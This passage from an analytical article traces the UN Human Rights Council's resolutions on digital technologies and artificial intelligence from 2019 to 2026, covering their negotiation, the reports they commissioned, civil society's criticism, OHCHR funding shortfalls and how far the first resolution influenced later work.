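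In another statement to the Council, the ICJ noted the Committee's study but welcomed the High Commissioner's proposals for a ban on some AI applications and a moratorium on remote biometric recognition. Those proposals gave campaigners specific demands to make of governments.

Malhotra asked for more work for the Committee. He said it had received no new request from the Council since 2020 and had offered four research proposals, including one on climate protection technologies and human rights. Russia's delegate doubted whether the Committee had the expertise for that subject, and Malhotra replied that its members had specialised scientific knowledge. Brazil, speaking for thirteen Latin American countries, asked how the Council could better support the Committee as a think tank.

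## What later resolutions and reports took from it

The Human Rights Council adopted further resolutions on new and emerging digital technologies in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The same six states led the negotiations each time, and each resolution gave OHCHR more work. The Council also began to address the risks it had left out of 41/11.

### Risks and human oversight in 2021

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 47/23 on 13 July 2021, eight weeks after the date on the Advisory Committee's study. Unlike 41/11, it went to a vote and passed 44 to 0, with China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining. Russia and Cuba voted in favour. An Internet resolution on which China had called a vote passed the same day by almost the same margin.

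The preamble keeps the 2019 list of benefits and adds a list of rights at risk, including privacy, equality, freedom of expression and freedom of assembly. It mentions Internet shutdowns, censorship and unlawful surveillance as harmful responses to COVID-19. It repeats that the effects of technology depend on a country's capacities and level of development. But it adds that every state has a duty to protect human rights "online and offline", which makes it harder for a government to use national circumstances as an excuse.

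The Council also called for "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", which means that a person can check what an automated system does and correct or stop it. For example, a caseworker might review a computer's decision to end someone's benefits before it takes effect. The resolution does not define human oversight, so the term might also cover a clerk who approves hundreds of such decisions an hour. The Council said it was "reiterating" the point, but 41/11 does not mention it, so the drafters probably took the language from another UN text.

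The Council asked OHCHR to hold two expert consultations and report on them. The first report, A/HRC/50/56 (2022), covered how technology companies should apply the UN Guiding Principles. The second, A/HRC/53/42 (2023), covered technical standards, the shared specifications that allow products from different manufacturers to work together. A standard can affect people's rights without mentioning them. For instance, a mobile network's specification may determine how easily an outsider can track a particular phone.

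ECNL's *Did the UN Human Rights Council strengthen protection of civic space* (2021) compares resolution 47/23 with two other texts from the same session, the Internet resolution and one on civil society. It finds that all three include companies' responsibility to respect human rights, so 47/23 was part of a wider change in the Council's language. ECNL wanted human rights defenders and marginalised groups to have a real part in the follow-up work.

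### The turn to AI in 2023

On 14 July 2023 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 53/29 without a vote. According to the Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*, China and India dissociated themselves from the consensus, a step that lets a state record its reservations without forcing a vote. China's delegate objected to "controversial content". India had sponsored 41/11 and voted for 47/23, but its support ended as the resolutions became more specific.

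Global Partners Digital, which sent the negotiators written suggestions, reports that the core group chose to focus on AI. The timing was unsurprising, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than eight months earlier. The sponsors formally kept their holistic approach by repeating word for word the opening operative paragraph of 47/23, which reaffirms it, and then added a long paragraph on AI.

That paragraph has six parts. They cover:

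- safety, impact assessments, remedies and human oversight
- discrimination, including audits of training data for bias
- transparency, and explanations of decisions that AI supports
- the collection, sharing and deletion of data
- states' capacity to oversee AI and enforce the rules
- research on preventing disinformation and hate speech while protecting free expression

This is far more detail than 41/11 offered, but the wording is weak because the Council "highlights the importance" of paying attention to these matters without specifying who should act. Its September 2019 privacy resolution had explicitly addressed requests to states and companies.

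The first three resolutions in the series treat AI, human oversight and the role of companies as follows:

| | 41/11 (2019) | 47/23 (2021) | 53/29 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI by name | Absent | Absent | Benefits and risks in the preamble, and a six-part operative paragraph |
| Human oversight | Absent | In the preamble, for all digital technologies | In the preamble, and twice in the paragraph on AI |
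| Company responsibility | Recalls the UN Guiding Principles | Encourages technology companies to implement them and mentions human rights due diligence | Explains the responsibility: avoid causing harm, address it when it occurs, and try to prevent harm through business partners |

The most disputed sentence in 53/29 is in the preamble, where the Council stressed that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights". Global Partners Digital and ARTICLE 19 had wanted a recommendation to halt or ban systems incompatible with human rights law, as the High Commissioner had proposed in her 2021 privacy report. Global Partners Digital calls the final wording a weakened compromise that sets no red line. ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* makes the same criticism.

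The criticism is fair, and the text is even vaguer than Global Partners Digital suggests. The organisation treats behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals as examples of unacceptable risk, but the resolution lists them among uses that can entail "serious risks" without appropriate safeguards. The Council did not identify any application as unacceptable, so a government that scores its citizens could accept the sentence and maintain that it refers to something else. The European Commission had used "unacceptable risk" in 2021 for practices that its proposed AI law would prohibit, but the Council adopted similar language without the prohibition.

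Global Partners Digital also criticized the text for not requiring safeguards before anyone deploys an AI system, and for not mentioning migrants, refugees and stateless people, whom AI systems at borders can severely affect. It welcomed the resolution's coverage of economic and social rights as well as privacy and free expression.

The Council requested two more reports. One, A/HRC/56/45, was to map what UN human rights bodies had already done on digital technologies and identify gaps. The other, due in 2025, was to revisit technology companies, with attention to AI. The Council also asked the High Commissioner to expand the capacity of his office (OHCHR) to advise governments and other UN bodies. ARTICLE 19 welcomed OHCHR's larger role and urged states and companies to ban technologies that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

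### Coordination in 2025

The Council adopted resolution 59/11 without a vote on 7 July 2025. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025), South Korea's ambassador, Yun Seong Deok, introduced the draft as a response to gaps in earlier work. He said that UN bodies were poorly coordinated and that their work overlapped, sometimes contradicted itself and too often was not implemented.

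The resolution called for three things:

- regular meetings of the UN human rights mechanisms and other UN bodies that work on digital technology
- a study, building on the mapping report, to clarify what human rights require of states and companies throughout the life of a technology
- a meeting at which states, companies, academics and civil society would share good practice

In 2019 the sponsors complained that the Council looked at technologies one at a time. By 2025 they were trying to coordinate the many UN bodies that had taken up the subject. Their own series of resolutions had added to this activity, and in 2023 Global Partners Digital warned that OHCHR's new tasks could duplicate other UN work.

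Resolution 59/11 also moved closer to what campaigners had wanted two years earlier. Czechia's delegate welcomed language asking governments and others to refrain from using AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. He said it came from General Assembly resolution 78/213, from a session that opened two months after the Council adopted 53/29. Each government still judges whether its own systems comply.

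China joined the consensus this time, with reservations. Its delegate thought the paragraph on the planned meeting did not clearly reflect the Council's rules on NGO participation, and he objected to language that states had not agreed on.

### A 2026 report and a shortage of money

OHCHR submitted a report on AI and human rights due diligence to the Council's sixty-second session in mid-2026. Human rights due diligence is the continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people's rights. The UN Guiding Principles set it out as a responsibility of companies, but this report applies it to states. *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by the digital policy project CADE, describes a duty that covers AI that governments design, buy, sell or operate, with particular concern for high-risk public and military uses. A police force would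 therefore have to examine a facial recognition system before buying it and keep checking it afterwards.

The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists recommendations that appear to come from the same report. States should invest in independent risk assessments that involve the people affected, and combine regulation with incentives to hold companies accountable. The list also includes excessive claims of trade secrecy as an obstacle to justice. Someone challenging an automated decision may need to know how the system reached it, and a company can withhold that information as a trade secret.

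It is unclear which resolution requested the 2026 report. Resolution 59/11 is the obvious candidate, because the study it ordered also concerned states' obligations throughout the life of a technology. However, that study was to cover companies as well as states, and digital technologies in general, while the 2026 report focuses on states and AI.

By then OHCHR was struggling to pay for the Council's requests. On 16 June 2025, three weeks before the Council adopted 59/11, the High Commissioner wrote to its President that his office could not deliver some mandated activities in 2025 or 2026. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council concludes fifty-ninth regular session* (2025) records that the Council responded with a decision expressing concern. Resolution 59/11 needed $107,200, about twice as much as 41/11. Germany's delegate nonetheless praised the sponsors for keeping the cost down.

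In August 2026, Deputy High Commissioner Awa Dabo said that OHCHR's regular budget had fallen from $246.5 million in 2025 to $221.2 million in 2026, and that the office had received only about 80 per cent of its allotment, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*. She said the office could not hire for some new posts and special procedures experts could make only about one country visit a year. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a joint civil society statement, adds that cuts to reporting and resources had affected about one in four of the thematic mandates.

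The shortage also affected the Advisory Committee. The Committee's studies cost little, but its experts need OHCHR to organise their sessions, and OHCHR could not organise the thirty-fifth, planned for that August.

The digital technology series continued. At the same meeting, South Korea's delegate said that the discussion that resolution 59/11 mandated for states, companies and civil society should take place between the Council's sixty-third and sixty-fourth sessions. That would be more than a year after the Council ordered it. The delegate did not attribute the timing to the funding crisis.

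### A resolution on AI from a different group

On 6 October 2026 the Council adopted resolution 63/15, on the implications of artificial intelligence for human rights, without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany, a law professor and fellow at Oxford, calls it the first detailed Council resolution only on the human rights impacts of AI. He counts as its predecessors the 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025 resolutions, which dealt with digital technologies more broadly.

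The initiative came from Bangladesh. A Bangla-language news report, bdnews24's *UN Adopts Bangladesh-Led Resolution on AI* (2026), lists the core group as Algeria, Austria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. Austria is the only member that also belonged to the 2019 group. South Korea, which had led the series on digital technologies, was not in the new group, nor were Brazil, Denmark, Morocco or Singapore.

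Some friction between the two groups is possible. At the August meeting, Bangladesh's delegate promised that the draft would not duplicate existing work or create parallel mechanisms. South Korea's delegate later announced a joint statement from the older group that would emphasise coherence and the use of existing processes. Neither criticised the other, and the UN's shortage of money gave everyone a reason to stress efficiency.

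Shany counts 13 co-sponsors of the new resolution, from four UN regions, compared with 53 on the 2019 draft. The new resolution may have had more than 13, because states often sign late. In 2025, for instance, the Council's President announced that 21 more states had joined the sponsors of 59/11 just before its adoption.

The resolution has 23 operative paragraphs. According to Shany's summary, they confirm that international law applies to the design, use and governance of AI, and call on states to consider human rights when they write AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm. The preamble calls for "meaningful human oversight". This is a stronger phrase than the one in 47/23, because a clerk who merely approves a computer's decisions would have difficulty meeting that standard. The preamble also mentions effective remedies, children, victims of racism, the environment and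 languages for which little digital material exists.

Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, an ICJ assessment of the session, emphasises a different concern, the need to prevent technical capacity from being concentrated in a few hands. He presents the later resolution as an initiative of the Global South, which is broadly right, although Austria and Greece helped to lead it. In the preamble, the Council asks for technology transfer, access to open models and full participation by developing countries. In 41/11 it had made a more general point about cooperation and digital divides.

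Shany welcomes 63/15 but concludes that it "falls short in several ways". He judges it by a demanding standard, having already argued in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025) for an international bill of human rights for AI, a much larger step than a non-binding resolution.

The ISHR statement raised more specific objections. It criticised the text for not sufficiently addressing AI surveillance or the rights to assembly and association, and called for stronger language on marginalised groups. A resolution devoted to AI was a natural place to go further on surveillance, since the Advisory Committee's study had included it among the harms five years earlier and resolution 53/29 had listed tracking and facial recognition as serious risks.

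The High Commissioner, Volker Türk, had also made stronger requests of states than those in Shany's summary. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported that on the session's opening day he called on governments to agree on limits for AI and to establish independent verification of its safety. He also planned to write to AI companies, urging them to reduce the risks within their control.

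### How much of this came from 41/11

Later resolutions rarely cite 41/11. The Council recalled it by number in 47/23, but 53/29 lists 47/23 and seven other resolutions and leaves out 41/11. UN drafters commonly cite the latest text in a series, so the omission does not mean that they had rejected the first one. South Korea's ambassador presented 41/11 as the starting point when he introduced the 2025 draft. These references show that 41/11 belongs to the series, but they are weak evidence that it changed anyone's decisions.

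The commissioned work is better evidence of the resolution's influence. Resolution 41/11 led to the study, which the Council took note of in 47/23 when it requested the reports on companies and technical standards. In 53/29 it took note of both reports and requested the mapping report. The study requested in 59/11 was to build on that mapping report. The Council also used the work it commissioned. For example, after OHCHR reported on technical standards, 53/29 urged standards bodies to develop human rights expertise and work more openly. The Council might have requested some of this work anyway, but the series of resolutions gave the sponsors a regular occasion to ask for it.

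Global Partners Digital says the Advisory Committee's study called for a systematic review of human rights and new technologies in the UN. It says the Council included this request in resolution 47/23, which led to the standards report. The order of events is right, but 47/23 asked for two consultations on particular subjects, not a systematic review. The mapping report requested in 2023 fits the Committee's proposal better.

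In *Denmark and the core group on new and emerging digital technologies*, Lee (2021), then South Korea's ambassador, told the Council on the core group's behalf that 47/23 followed the recommendations in the Committee's study by emphasising the broad range of human rights effects and a holistic approach. The resolution's preamble partly supports this claim. It refers to "a holistic understanding of technology" and "holistic governance", which match two of the study's three pillars, and 53/29 repeats both phrases.

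The sponsors had called for a holistic approach in March 2019, before they commissioned the study. Lee thanked the Committee for consulting closely with member states, including the core group, while drafting it. The sponsors therefore had a chance to influence the recommendations they later followed. The study probably gave them more precise language and expert backing for a position they already held.

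Much of the AI content later added to the series came from other sources. The list of dangerous uses in resolution 53/29 closely follows the Council's September 2019 privacy resolution. The main addition is "the generation of synthetic photorealistic images", which reflects the spread of image generators since then. The proposal to ban some systems came from the High Commissioner's report on privacy, and the 2025 language on refraining from their use came from the General Assembly.

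UNESCO and the UN General Assembly were also developing standards. The Council noted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 53/29, and the United States led the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI, according to ARTICLE 19 and other organisations. By 2026 the drafters of 63/15 could draw on these, on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, and on an international scientific panel on AI. The Council would very probably have adopted a resolution on AI without 41/11, because so many UN bodies had taken up the subject.

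It is harder to show that the resolution affected national law or company conduct. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that states were increasingly moving from voluntary AI guidelines to binding legislation, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. That trend came after 41/11, but governments had many other reasons to legislate, and the resolution had not asked them to. Better evidence would be a bill whose drafters relied on the Advisory Committee's study, or a company that changed a product after one of OHCHR's consultations, but no such case has come to light.
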